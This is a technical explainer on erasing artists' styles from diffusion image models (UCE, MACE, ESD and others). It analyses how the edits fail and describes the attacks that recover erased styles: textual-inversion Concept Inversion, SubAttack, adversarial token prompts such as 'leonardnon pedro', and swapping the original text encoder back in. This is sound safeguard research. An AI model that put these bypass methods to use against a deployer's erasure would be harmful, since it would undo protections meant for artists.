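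$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2.$$

The first sum measures how far the output for each erased name is from the output for "art". The second measures how far the outputs for the preserved names have moved. When a name has several tokens, the method uses the last one, presumably because the text encoder has processed the whole name by then.

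Both sums are quadratic in $W$, so the minimum lies where the derivative is zero:

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}(Wc_i-v_i^*)c_i^T+\sum_{c_j\in P}(Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j)c_j^T=0.$$

Moving every term with $W$ to one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the closed-form solution. It is shorter in matrix form, with the embeddings of the erased names as the columns of $C_E$, those of the preserved names as the columns of $C_P$, and the desired outputs as the columns of $V^*$:

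$$W=\big(V^*C_E^T+W_{\text{old}}C_PC_P^T\big)\big(C_EC_E^T+C_PC_P^T\big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists only if the embeddings on the two lists together span all 768 dimensions of the embedding space, which short lists can't do. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add 768 artificial embeddings to the preserved list, each with a 1 in a different position and zeros everywhere else.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) reports times of about 4 seconds for UCE and 53 minutes for Erased Stable Diffusion on an A100 GPU. The time depends on the implementation, since *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) reports that UCE took an average of 667 seconds to erase an art style.

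### Two earlier editing methods

UCE generalises TIME, which changes an image model's defaults for details that a prompt leaves unspecified. A user might give TIME the prompts "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses" to make roses blue by default. TIME's objective contains UCE's first sum but replaces the second with a general penalty on changes to the matrix, $\lambda\lVert W-W_{\text{old}}\rVert_F^2$. UCE gives the same solution if the preserved list contains only the artificial embeddings, scaled to match $\lambda$. The penalty protects every direction equally, so an edit that makes doctors female by default may do the same to teachers. UCE lets the developer add teachers to the list of concepts to preserve.

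The other predecessor, MEMIT, edits many facts at once in a language model. It solves for the change in the weights, $\Delta W=W-W_{\text{old}}$. Subtracting $W_{\text{old}}$ from UCE's solution gives the same form:

$$\Delta W=(V^*-W_{\text{old}}C_E)\,C_E^T\,(C_EC_E^T+C_PC_P^T)^{-1}.$$

This version makes side effects easier to see. Suppose the developer erases one artist with embedding $a$, and write $N$ for the matrix inside the last bracket. The output for any other embedding $p$ then changes by

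$$\Delta W\,p=(v^*-W_{\text{old}}a)\,(a^TN^{-1}p).$$

The first factor is the shift the developer intended for the erased artist. The second is a single number that depends on how much $p$ overlaps with $a$ once the preserved list is taken into account. Every other word or name therefore moves along the same line as the erased artist, by a distance that ranges from almost nothing to a large shift.

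### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that embeddings consist of only two numbers and that the old matrix is the identity, so each output equals its input. The artist to erase has the embedding (1, 0), the replacement "art" has (0, 1), and an artist to preserve has (0.6, 0.8). The formula gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\1.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

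The new matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, as the developer asked. With TIME's general penalty at $\lambda=0.1$ and no preserved artist, the second artist's output would have moved from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.05, 1.35).

But the new matrix is also invertible, which means that some input still leads to every possible output. The input (−1/3, 4/3) gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1/3\\4/3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

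the artist's old output. The edit has moved the style to another address. Someone who types the artist's name gets "art", while someone who can supply (−1/3, 4/3) gets the artist.

The edit also changed "art", which was not on the preserved list. Its output is now (0.75, 0.25), which is closer to the artist's old output than to its own old output. The developer can add "art" to the list, but three requirements in two dimensions cannot all hold exactly. The least-squares compromise is a matrix with rows (0.18, 0.24) and (0.82, 0.76). With this matrix, the output for the artist's name is (0.18, 0.82), which keeps a trace of its old output, and the preserved artist's output moves to (0.3, 1.1).

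This second matrix is also invertible, but the input that produces the artist's old output is about (−12.7, 13.7). That input has a length of almost 19, while the other embeddings in the example all have a length of 1. An attacker who can only type text might never get the encoder to produce anything like it. Invertibility therefore doesn't prove that anyone can recover a real style.

A real model also has many layers, each with keys as well as values, and a single input would have to restore all of them. After an edit by training, which changes each matrix differently, there may be no such input. With UCE there usually is one. Because every target is itself an output of the old matrix, $W_{\text{old}}$ factors out of the solution, and Novello and Tonello write it this way:

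$$W=W_{\text{old}}A,\qquad A=\big(C_*C_E^T+C_PC_P^T\big)\big(C_EC_E^T+C_PC_P^T\big)^{-1}.$$

Every column of $C_*$ is the replacement's embedding. $A$ contains only embeddings, so it is the same for keys and values in all 16 layers. If $A$ is invertible, the vector $A^{-1}a$ restores the artist's old keys and values in every layer. Applying $A^{-1}$ to every token's embedding would make the edited model behave like the original on the whole prompt. Either change has to be made between the text encoder and the U-Net, which only people who run the model themselves can do. Textual inversion gives less control than this but more than an ordinary prompt, because it can choose any word embedding but still passes it through the encoder.

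### How many artists at once

To test the method's limits, Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased the styles of some in a single edit and put the rest on the preserved list. They then generated pictures from everyday captions.

| Artists erased | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.49 | 31.32 | – |
| 1 | 14.37 | 31.35 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 15.56 | 31.48 | 0.13 |
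| 50 | 15.10 | 31.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 | 0.47 |

Image quality and the match between picture and caption stay near the original model's when up to 100 artists are erased, but both collapse at 500. Gandikota and colleagues didn't report a value between 100 and 500, so it's unclear where between them the model breaks down. Part of the collapse may occur because the list of preserved artists shrinks as more are erased, from 900 names at 100 erasures to none at 1,000.

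"Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models" suggests that a model needs a "critical mass of artists" to remain good at drawing. A simpler explanation is that the formula has to flatten many of the 768 dimensions of the embedding space to map 500 names to the output for "art", and the words in everyday captions depend on the same dimensions.

Paintings degrade after fewer erasures than everyday scenes do. For artists who were neither erased nor preserved, LPIPS began to rise noticeably after 100 erasures, and the researchers saw changes in quality after 300. Even when they erased only ten artists, they had to preserve at least 500 to leave 100 other artists almost unchanged. A developer who wants to honour ten requests therefore has to compile a list of hundreds of artists to protect, and the styles of artists missing from it may still change.

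The table doesn't show whether UCE erased all 100 styles, because everyday captions don't mention artists. Gandikota and colleagues use sample pictures to support the claim that it did. A test on celebrities in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* gives reason for doubt. After UCE had erased ten people, a face-recognition program still identified them in 2% of images, but after it had erased 100, the program identified them in 59%. The test used the same formula, though on faces rather than styles, and the lists of concepts to preserve may have differed.

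### Concept Ablation and MACE

Concept Ablation, also from 2023, has the same goal as UCE but uses fine-tuning. One version trains the model until its noise estimate for the artist's name matches its estimate for a broader concept such as "painting". Another trains the model on pictures of the broader concept, captioned with prompts that name the artist. UCE matches the outputs of individual matrices, whereas Concept Ablation matches the output of the whole network. That output is closer to what a user sees, but matching it takes much longer. Novello and Tonello needed 17 minutes to run Concept Ablation on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model.

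Gandikota and colleagues found that Concept Ablation erased styles less thoroughly as the number of artists grew. Its developers recommend 100 training steps per concept, but Gandikota and colleagues stopped at 1,000 steps in total because the model deteriorated beyond that. With 100 artists, each got only about ten steps, which put the method at a disadvantage. The result is still a fair criticism of how well Concept Ablation scales, but it is weak evidence of how well it erases a single artist.

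MACE (mass concept erasure) followed in 2024 and combines formulas with training. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes it as an extension of UCE that handles up to 100 concepts. MACE first adjusts the cross-attention layers with a closed-form solution. It then trains a separate LoRA for each concept to reduce attention from the image to that concept's words. This training concentrates on the later, less noisy stages of generation. Finally, a second formula, designed to keep the LoRAs from interfering with one another, merges them all into the model's weights.

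MACE's extra work helps when many concepts are being erased. In the celebrity test, MACE reduced recognition of the 100 erased people to 8%, and the program still recognised 92% of the people who were meant to stay, compared with 77% after UCE. MACE took half an hour and UCE about two seconds. For single artists, MACE has no consistent advantage. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure* reports a CLIP score of 23.5 for Van Gogh prompts after MACE and 21.2 after UCE, where lower means more thorough erasure, but MACE did better for Monet.

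### Damage to similar artists

The formula for $\Delta W\,p$ suggests that an edit does most harm to names whose embeddings resemble the erased one. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound on this harm for UCE. If the overlap between a preserved name and the erased one, measured with $N^{-1}$, is at least $\lambda$ times the erased name's overlap with itself, then the preserved name's output moves at least $\lambda$ times as far as the erased artist's. Being on the preserved list doesn't prevent this, because least squares keeps the total error small but may miss any single requirement.

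Amara and colleagues measured this kind of damage in generated images. They chose 15 famous painters and paired each with similar artists, such as Cézanne and Émile Bernard for Van Gogh, or Mary Cassatt and Berthe Morisot for Degas. They then erased each painter from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods. For every artist, they generated ten images for each of more than ten prompts and used CLIP to determine which artist each image matched. Where a method needed a replacement concept, they used an empty prompt, so their version of UCE mapped the painter's name to an empty prompt rather than to "art".

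CLIP recognised the similar artists in 69% of the original model's pictures. After UCE the figure was 61%, after MACE 49% and after Erased Stable Diffusion 40%. It fell to 27% and 23% for AdvUnlearn and Receler, two methods that train against adversarial prompts. UCE affected the similar artists least of these methods, but its erasure was weaker. CLIP still recognised the erased painters in 21% of its pictures, compared with 9% for Receler. In the paper's examples, erasing Degas visibly changed images in the style of Cassatt, and erasing Kandinsky removed the geometric forms from images in the style of Malevich.

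The researchers found similar damage to subjects. UCE's average for look-alike objects fell only from 85% to 83%, but some objects fared much worse. Erasing "goat", for example, reduced the share of recognisable sheep from 99% to 37%. Unrelated objects were safe, and erasing "cat" with any of the methods had no measurable effect on pictures of houses or hot-air balloons. Even where UCE kept a concept recognisable, quality could suffer. Eleven people each compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that had not been erased, with one picture in each pair from the original model and one from a UCE model. They tended to prefer the original for quality and freedom from distortions, but were closer to neutral on how well the pictures matched the prompt.

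Adding similar concepts to the preserved list can partly protect them, but it can also weaken the erasure. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and other relatives to the list one at a time, the relatives improved but distortions remained, and the cat gradually came back. The two-dimensional example shows the same conflict, since protecting "art" left a trace of the artist in the output for the artist's name. Using a more closely related replacement didn't reliably help either. Similar styles still came out poorly when the researchers erased Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism" as the replacement.

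Wei and colleagues reach a very different ranking. They erased 40 art styles and tested each edited model on ten random styles and the five styles most similar to the erased one. They used the 129-class style classifier from *To Generate or Not?* instead of CLIP. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which each study's classifier recognised a style that was meant to be kept.

| Model | Similar artists (Amara and colleagues) | Similar styles (Wei and colleagues) | Random styles (Wei and colleagues) |
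|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.0 | 68.7 | 67.5 |
| UCE | 61.0 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| MACE | 49.2 | 58.1 | 62.4 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 40.3 | 20.0 | 31.3 |
| Concept Ablation | not tested | 27.7 | 39.5 |

UCE does less harm than the other closed-form method in the first study, but in the second it destroys more than half of the similar styles, while MACE preserves most of them. The choice of classifier probably explains part of the gap, since CLIP may score a picture as correct when it has the right subject but has lost the style. The replacement concepts and preserved lists also affect the results, and for UCE the effect can be large. A developer can't rely on either ranking without repeating the test with their own settings. In both studies, Erased Stable Diffusion harms similar artists more than UCE or MACE does, and in Wei and colleagues' data all four methods harm similar styles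 more than random ones.

### Closed-form edits in 2026

Much of the recent work keeps UCE's speed and tries to limit its side effects. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues replace the second sum in the objective with a strict condition, $\Delta W\,c_j=0$ for every preserved name, so the edit can use only directions at right angles to all the preserved embeddings. In tests with Warhol, Caravaggio, Picasso, Rembrandt and Van Gogh, a CLIP-based score for the erased artist fell from 79.5% to 11.7% on average, while with UCE it fell to 14.5%. The score for the other four fell by 0.5 points, compared with 1.1 for UCE. These painters have little in common, so the test is better evidence of how the edit affects dissimilar styles than similar ones.

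Even with the strict condition, preservation wasn't perfect. An artist's name doesn't have one fixed embedding, because the encoder's output changes with the name's position in the prompt and the words around it. The condition protects only the exact vectors on the list. Every method that works from a list of names has the same limitation. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses this by building its edit from cross-attention outputs during image generation, which depend on the partly generated image as well as the text embeddings.

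UCE has another weakness when requests arrive one at a time. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) erased 100 celebrities in 100 successive edits. With UCE, the share of people meant to stay who were still recognisable fell from 71% to zero. One cause is that the edits share a replacement, which earlier edits can change. In the two-dimensional example, the first edit moved "art" to (0.75, 0.25), so a second artist redirected to "art" would receive mostly the first artist's old output. Wu and colleagues' method, CEASE, holds the replacement fixed and, when it detects interference, keeps each new edit away from the main directions of earlier ones. With CEASE, 66% of the people meant to stay were recognisable, as were 3.5% of the erased ones. For artistic styles, the researchers report an FID on everyday captions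 73% lower than with the best earlier method.

If an edit keeps the replacement's output fixed and also maps the artist's embedding exactly to that output, two different embeddings share it and $A$ is no longer invertible. No single vector then restores the artist's old keys and values in every layer. But the edit removes only one of 768 dimensions, so a vector that comes close may still exist.

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure* multiplies each matrix by $P$, a rotation or reflection, instead of adding a correction to it. The new weights are $PW_{\text{old}}$, and $P$ preserves lengths and angles. The paper argues that a concept's meaning lies mainly in directions, while general image quality depends on the angles between them. Its CLIP scores for Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet prompts were all lower than UCE's, though only slightly for Van Gogh (21.1 against 21.2). Multiplying by the transpose of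 $P$ recovers the old matrix exactly, so the edit discards no information. Upman and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, leave the weights unchanged and adjust the values in cross-attention, along a direction that spares the concepts on a preserved list. That may suit a model offered through a website, but users of open weights could leave the adjustment out.

UCE also has trouble with larger models. Novello and Tonello found that it barely works on Stable Diffusion XL, whose key and value matrices hold 340 million parameters, 18 times as many as in version 1.5. After UCE was used to erase Van Gogh's style, a CLIP-based classifier still recognised it in 86% of pictures. Their own method, SPACE, adds a penalty that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, and it lowered the figure to 72%. But SPACE also weakened styles it wasn't meant to erase. Recognition of Picasso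 fell from 100% to 58%, a larger drop than Van Gogh's, and recognition of Warhol fell from 98% to 74%, while UCE had left them at 98% and 96%. These results don't support Novello and Tonello's claim that SPACE offers the best balance between erasure and preservation.

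## Concept Inversion: learning a new word for the erased style

Concept Inversion is textual inversion applied to an erased model. The attacker trains a new word on a few pictures by the erased artist, while the model's weights stay fixed. Pham and colleagues introduced the attack in 2023 and used it to recover styles erased by each of the seven methods they tested.

### Searching for an embedding that still works

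For each style, Pham and colleagues used six pictures from an image search. The objective is the squared error of the noise estimate, as in ordinary textual inversion, but the estimate comes from the erased model. Training took 1,000 steps on one GPU and changed only the 768 numbers in $v$, the vector for the placeholder word.

The earlier example with a single number in the latent grid shows why the search moves away from the artist's name. Suppose the correct value for a picture by the artist is 0.7, which is what the original model predicted from the name. After ESD, the model predicts −0.3 from the name and 0.2 without a prompt. The squared error is 1 with the name and 0.25 without a prompt, so the optimiser moves $v$ away from the name and towards any vector that brings the prediction closer to 0.7.

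Erasure training doesn't rule out such a vector. ESD trains only on the artist's name, and UCE's edit is usually invertible. Concept Inversion may not find the exact vector that undoes a UCE edit, but a close one is enough. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (July 2026) still uses Concept Inversion as one of its three attacks, and describes the method's search space as larger and more flexible than that of attacks that look for ordinary prompts.

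### The seven methods

Five of the seven methods that Pham and colleagues attacked change the model's weights: ESD, UCE, Concept Ablation, Selective Amnesia and Forget-Me-Not. Selective Amnesia trains the model to generate substitute images when prompted with the artist's name, and penalises changes to weights that matter for other images. Forget-Me-Not trains the cross-attention layers to reduce their attention to the name. The other two, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, act only during generation.

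Pham and colleagues used the published ESD models and, for the other methods, mostly ran the developers' own code. Forget-Me-Not's developers had released scripts only for erasing people's likenesses, so Pham and colleagues adjusted the settings until the styles disappeared. The Forget-Me-Not results may therefore be a less reliable measure of how well the method can work.

Ordinary textual inversion was enough to recover styles erased by the five methods that edit weights, but it failed against negative prompts. Negative prompts leave the original weights unchanged, so textual inversion probably finds a vector that acts much like the artist's name, and the negative prompt cancels it just as it cancels the name.

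Pham and colleagues therefore trained the learned word, $c_*$, to make guidance with the negative prompt match ordinary guidance with the artist's name, $c$:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_*,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\right]\approx\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right].$$

In the earlier example, with a guidance scale of 7.5, the right-hand side is 3.95, and the left-hand side matches it if the model predicts 1.13 for the learned word. That is 0.93 above the prediction without a prompt, whereas the artist's name raised it by 0.5. The learned word must therefore produce the style at almost twice its normal strength to offset the negative prompt.

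Safe Latent Diffusion caused a similar problem, and its correction at each step also depends on the corrections at earlier steps, which would take too much memory to store during training. Pham and colleagues instead calculated the corrections at 35 evenly spaced time steps. This approximation recovered styles in most cases at the three weaker settings. It worked least well at the strongest setting, but that setting can also completely change what a picture shows.

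These two attacks matter mainly for websites that let users upload their own embeddings, since people who run the model themselves don't need the attacks.

### Ratings before and after the attack

Pham and colleagues studied six styles, using all six published ESD models. Their paper lists Tyler Edlin twice, along with *Ajin: Demi-Human*, Thomas Kinkade, Kelly McKernan and Van Gogh, so the missing artist is presumably Kilian Eng. They prompted each erased model with "A painting in the style of [artist name]", then replaced the name with the learned word.

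Fifty participants gave 96 responses each. For each response, they compared one image with five real works and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the style was the same. The 96 responses may cover one image for each combination of six styles and 16 kinds of image: real works, imitations by the original model, and pictures from each of the seven methods before and after the attack.

The mean rating for erased models was 1.31 when the prompt contained the artist's name and 3.7 when it contained the learned word. The published version of the paper, whose main text covers only four of the methods, gives 3.85 for the learned words. Its appendix has separate ratings for the other three:

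| Erasure method | Artist's name | Learned word |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Amnesia | 1.12 | 3.55 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 1.43 | 3.66 |
| Concept Ablation | 1.47 | 3.84 |

A gap of more than two points on a five-point scale, across 4,800 responses, leaves little doubt that the attack works. Pham and colleagues mention a few failures, but the models involved also produced poor pictures for prompts unrelated to the erased concept.

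Participants rated images made with the learned words higher than the original model's imitations. One likely reason is that an artist's name reflects everything the training data associates with the artist, while the optimiser fits a learned word to six selected works and may capture their subjects as well as their style. A word trained on Kinkade paintings could capture cottages with glowing windows as well as his handling of light, and participants who had just seen five similar paintings may have rated the images higher for both. The high ratings are strong evidence that people accept the images as the artist's style, but they don't show that the erased model fully retained that style.

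The learned words also worked in prompts for different scenes. When Pham and colleagues used CLIP to measure the results, the erased models performed about as well as the original model.

### Input filtering

Pham and colleagues suspected that erasure methods act as a filter on the input. A literal filter would check the prompt for an artist's name before the model runs. An erased model has no such check, but it behaves similarly if the edit changes its output only for prompts containing the name or closely related text.

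The appendix to the published paper expresses this in terms of probability. Let $x$ be an image in the erased style and $y$ the input to the model. The erasure methods lower $P_\theta(x\mid y)$, the probability of the image given the input, but only for certain inputs. To remove the style altogether, a developer would have to lower $P_\theta(x)$, the image's probability across all inputs, which is too hard to calculate. Pham and colleagues suggest training against the inputs an attacker would find, but warn that the models that best resisted their attack tended to produce distorted pictures.

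The paper's most interesting evidence for the hypothesis is that words learned for Van Gogh on erased models also produced his style in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The examples come from ESD, Forget-Me-Not, Selective Amnesia and Safe Latent Diffusion.

A learned word that produces the style in both the original and the edited model suggests that several inputs could produce the style from the start, and that the edit blocked only some of them. The published version of the paper is close to this reading. It says that some embeddings trigger the style in both models, and that "some degree of input filtering" occurs. The first version concluded instead that erasure remaps a concept to new embeddings. But a remapped style would probably behave like the one in the two-dimensional example of UCE, where the input (−1/3, 4/3) gave the artist's old output only after the edit.

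Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, also tested the reverse, learning embeddings on the original model and supplying them to erased ones. They used everyday objects instead of styles. An attacker who does this doesn't need a copy of the erased model's weights, only a way to enter an embedding.

It is less clear how far the hypothesis applies to other kinds of edit. In the style experiments, at least four of the five weight-editing methods changed only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the U-Net. Such edits are the most likely to resemble an input filter. Pham and colleagues' results for styles therefore don't show that edits to the layers that produce the picture have the same weakness.

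### Recovered or taught afresh?

*Controllable Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) describes textual inversion as a way to introduce a concept that the model did not originally contain. The method was not meant to test for hidden knowledge. *Inversion-Based Style Transfer with Diffusion Models* (2022) learns an embedding from a single painting while the model stays frozen. If six pictures are enough to describe any style to any model, then reproducing a style with an erased model does not show whether the edit removed it.

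Pham and colleagues anticipated the objection and ran two controls. In the first, they searched LAION-5B, a large public dataset of captioned images, for four film characters. Sonic the Hedgehog and Miles Morales appeared many times, Gwen Stacy only a few times, and Spider-Man 2099 not at all, because his film came out after the dataset. Textual inversion on Stable Diffusion worked much worse for the last two. The second control was the experiment with handwritten digits, in which textual inversion produced worse zeros with the model trained without any.

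Both results are informative because the models had already learned many of the necessary parts. Spider-Man 2099 wears a variation on a very familiar costume, and the digit model had been trained on 6, 8 and 9, which contain closed loops. Textual inversion still couldn't assemble the parts properly. But the evidence consists of sample images for four characters and one digit, and textual inversion did worse on these rather than failing completely.

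The controls are also a poor match for a painting style. Viewers notice at once if a character's mask or colours are wrong, but thick strokes, strong outlines and unnatural colours occur in the work of hundreds of painters, and a suitable mixture of them may convince most people. In the ESD user study, works by a similar human artist scored almost as high as the original model's imitations. An embedding that produced only a similar style might therefore count as a successful recovery.

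Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), some of whom had also developed ESD, ran a better control in *Opt-In Art*. They trained an image model from scratch on about nine million photographs, after removing paintings, drawings and other art as thoroughly as they could. They also replaced the usual text encoder, which is trained on both images and text, with one trained only on text. When they applied textual inversion to paintings by Van Gogh, their model failed to produce his style, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded. Textual inversion therefore can't add a painter's style to a model trained almost entirely on photographs.

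But the same model learned the styles of 17 artists when Ren and colleagues trained a LoRA on 9 to 50 paintings by each. In 76% of comparisons, people preferred its imitations to those that Stable Diffusion produced from the artist's name. So Pham and colleagues' test, which keeps the weights fixed, is much more informative than one that allows fine-tuning.

A limitation remains, because Ren and colleagues' model lacks nearly all art rather than just one artist's work. They estimate that more than 191 million images, a third of a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, contain artwork. Training data without Van Gogh's work would still include Gauguin, Munch and many amateur imitations. The model's text encoder also differed from Stable Diffusion's, which may have contributed to the failure.

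Lu and colleagues applied textual inversion to models edited with different erasure methods. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept after the attack, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts in ordinary use. The results are averages over ten objects and three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol).

| Erasure method | Erased concept after attack (%) | Unrelated concepts (%) |
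|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 52.2 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to generate worse pictures of the concept. The task-vector method first trains the model to generate better ones, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction to that training.

All these rates would be high if textual inversion could teach any concept to any model. The low rates for the last two methods are hard to interpret, because those models had also become worse at unrelated concepts and may have lost some of the general abilities that textual inversion relies on. The two versions of ESD are easier to compare because they were almost equally good at unrelated concepts. The attack succeeded half as often on ESD-u, which changes the layers that produce the image, as on ESD-x, which changes only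 cross-attention. Its success therefore depends partly on what the edit left in the model. This may be less true of styles, because the average covers ten objects and only three styles.

The same doubt applies to other searches for erased concepts. *TINA* (2026) looks for a starting noise pattern, rather than a word, that makes an erased model reproduce a given picture, and calls success "definitive proof" that visual knowledge persists. Its successor, *TINA+* (2026), warns that with standard techniques even a random diffusion model can seem to contain a concept. Concept Inversion is less exposed to this problem because a learned word has only 768 numbers and must work with any starting noise, whereas a starting noise pattern in Stable Diffusion has 16,384, enough to encode much of a particular picture. Still, 768 numbers may be enough to specify a mix of familiar styles.

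The decisive experiment would be to train a model on a normal range of art with one painter left out, apply textual inversion to that painter's work, and have people rate the results alongside those from an erased model. None of these studies did this. It would be expensive but feasible, since Ren and colleagues trained their model in about 11,000 GPU-hours. Until then, Concept Inversion is strong evidence that an erased model can still produce pictures in an artist's style, but weaker evidence that it has kept something specific to that artist.

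The claim that nobody can circumvent ESD is false whether the style survived the edit or the attack assembled it from other artists' work. The second possibility would be harder to fix, because even retraining the model without the artist's pictures might not prevent the imitation.

### Turning learned embeddings into readable words

The 768 numbers of a learned word don't reveal what it contains. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, make the result readable by requiring the new vector to be a weighted sum of vectors for existing words:

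$$v=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0.$$

Each $v_i$ belongs to a token in the text encoder's vocabulary. A small neural network computes the weights $\alpha_i$. This network is trained on 100 images that the original model generated from the concept's name, while the erased model stays fixed. The tokens with large weights show what the learned word consists of.

Their attack, SubAttack, learns five such vectors. After finding one, it removes that vector's direction from every vector in the vocabulary and searches again, so each new vector is at right angles to the previous ones. Chen and colleagues count the attack as successful if any of the five brings the concept back.

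For Van Gogh, the important tokens included "vincent", "gogh" and "vangogh". Others named painters with related styles ("munch" and "monet") or referred to his subjects ("oats" and "nighter"). Direct references to the artist were most common in the UCE model. The token "oats" supports the suspicion that learned words capture subject matter as well as style.

The word lists should be read with caution because the method partly determines them in advance. By default, SubAttack uses only the 5,000 tokens that CLIP rates as most similar to the target, and those closest to "Van Gogh" very likely include some that refer to painters. The restriction also affects the attack's success rate, which fell from 98% to 28% when Chen and colleagues used the whole vocabulary in a test on a different concept.

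The readable words worked at least as well as unrestricted ones. The table shows how often the WikiArt style classifier placed Van Gogh among its top three predictions, across 900 combinations of prompt and starting noise. The last column shows the results of a new SubAttack after Chen and colleagues added a defence.

| Erased model | Artist's name (%) | Concept Inversion (%) | SubAttack (%) | SubAttack after defence (%) |
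|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 5.8 | 75.2 | 81.0 | 17.0 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 21.6 | 93.3 | 96.3 | 22.8 |
| UCE | 71.4 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 14.3 |

SubAttack has an advantage in this comparison because it gets five attempts at each picture, while Concept Inversion gets one. Recovering the style from the UCE model hardly required an attack, since the artist's name alone still produced it in 71% of pictures by this lenient measure. The ESD result is more informative, because Concept Inversion raised the rate from 6% to 75%.

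Chen and colleagues also tested their learned vectors in the original model. For these three methods, the vectors produced Van Gogh's style there in 84% to 88% of cases, which extends Pham and colleagues' finding to UCE. Chen and colleagues conclude that the erased models inherited the associations from the original.

That conclusion is plausible, but it is still unclear whether the attack recovers the style or teaches it afresh. "Gogh" and "vangogh" suggest that the edit left other routes to the artist's style intact, but "munch" and "monet" are what one would expect if the optimiser were assembling it from similar styles. Such a mixture would also work in the original model, which can produce the same similar styles. Chen and colleagues caution that the directions they find are neither unique nor a complete account of how the model represents a concept.

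### Removing the recovered directions

The defence, SubDefense, uses the same vectors in reverse. Chen and colleagues run their search on the erased model, collect the directions it finds in a matrix $V$, and remove them from every token in the vocabulary:

$$v_i'=v_i-V(V^TV)^{-1}V^Tv_i.$$

The method usually removes 100 of the 768 dimensions from each token's vector, leaving only the part at right angles to all the recovered directions. For Van Gogh, this reduced the success rate of a newly trained SubAttack on ESD from 81% to 17%, with similar reductions for the other models.

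It is much less effective against Concept Inversion, which doesn't have to build its word from the vocabulary. The program must therefore also remove the blocked directions from any embedding a user supplies. Even then, in a test on explicit images with ESD, blocking 100 directions reduced Concept Inversion's success rate only from 85% to 76%. Blocking more directions eventually lowered it to 9%, but image quality deteriorates sharply beyond 100.

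The defence can also affect other painters' styles. With 50 directions blocked, the CLIP score for Van Gogh prompts fell by 1.19 points, while Picasso's fell by 0.54 and Monet's by 0.39. Cézanne's and Rembrandt's rose slightly. Chen and colleagues didn't report this test for 100 directions, the number they used for their main Van Gogh results, so the damage to other styles at that setting is unknown.

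The defence has a simpler weakness when the model's weights are open. It changes the text encoder's vocabulary table, but the erasure methods in these tests leave the Stable Diffusion 1.4 encoder unchanged, so a user can download the original encoder, put it back, and skip the step that checks supplied embeddings. The defence is therefore better suited to a website that keeps the encoder on its own servers.

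## Adversarial prompts: reaching the style through ordinary tokens

Concept Inversion works only where a user can supply a vector in place of a word, but an adversarial prompt is ordinary text. It consists of a normal prompt plus a few tokens that an optimiser has chosen to make the erased concept reappear. Zhang and colleagues introduced one such attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, in 2023. For styles, it puts three tokens in front of the prompt. In one example, adding "leonardnon pedro" before "wheatfield with crows by vincent van gogh" recovered Van Gogh's style from an ESD model.

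Restricting the search to real tokens makes it harder, but also makes a success more informative. Stable Diffusion's text encoder has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, which gives roughly 120 trillion three-token sequences. Choosing one takes only 47 bits of information, about as much as six typed characters, while a learned word consists of 768 freely adjustable numbers. Three tokens can therefore hardly supply a style that the model lacks. They can still produce a similar style, for instance by naming another painter, so a success doesn't show whether the model has kept something specific to the erased artist.

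### Using the erased model as a classifier

An image model can also recognise pictures. Suppose someone adds noise to a painting and runs the model several times to estimate that noise, each time with a different description as the prompt. The description that fits the painting best usually gives the smallest error, because it supplies information about what lies under the noise. For a picture $x$ with noisy latent $z_t$, write the error as

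$$e(c)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

Zhang and colleagues treat $\exp(-e(c))$ as a measure of how likely the model is to draw $x$ from the description $c$. If all descriptions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule turns these values into the probability that a given description is the right one:

$$P(c_i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(-e(c_i))}{\sum_j\exp(-e(c_j))}.$$

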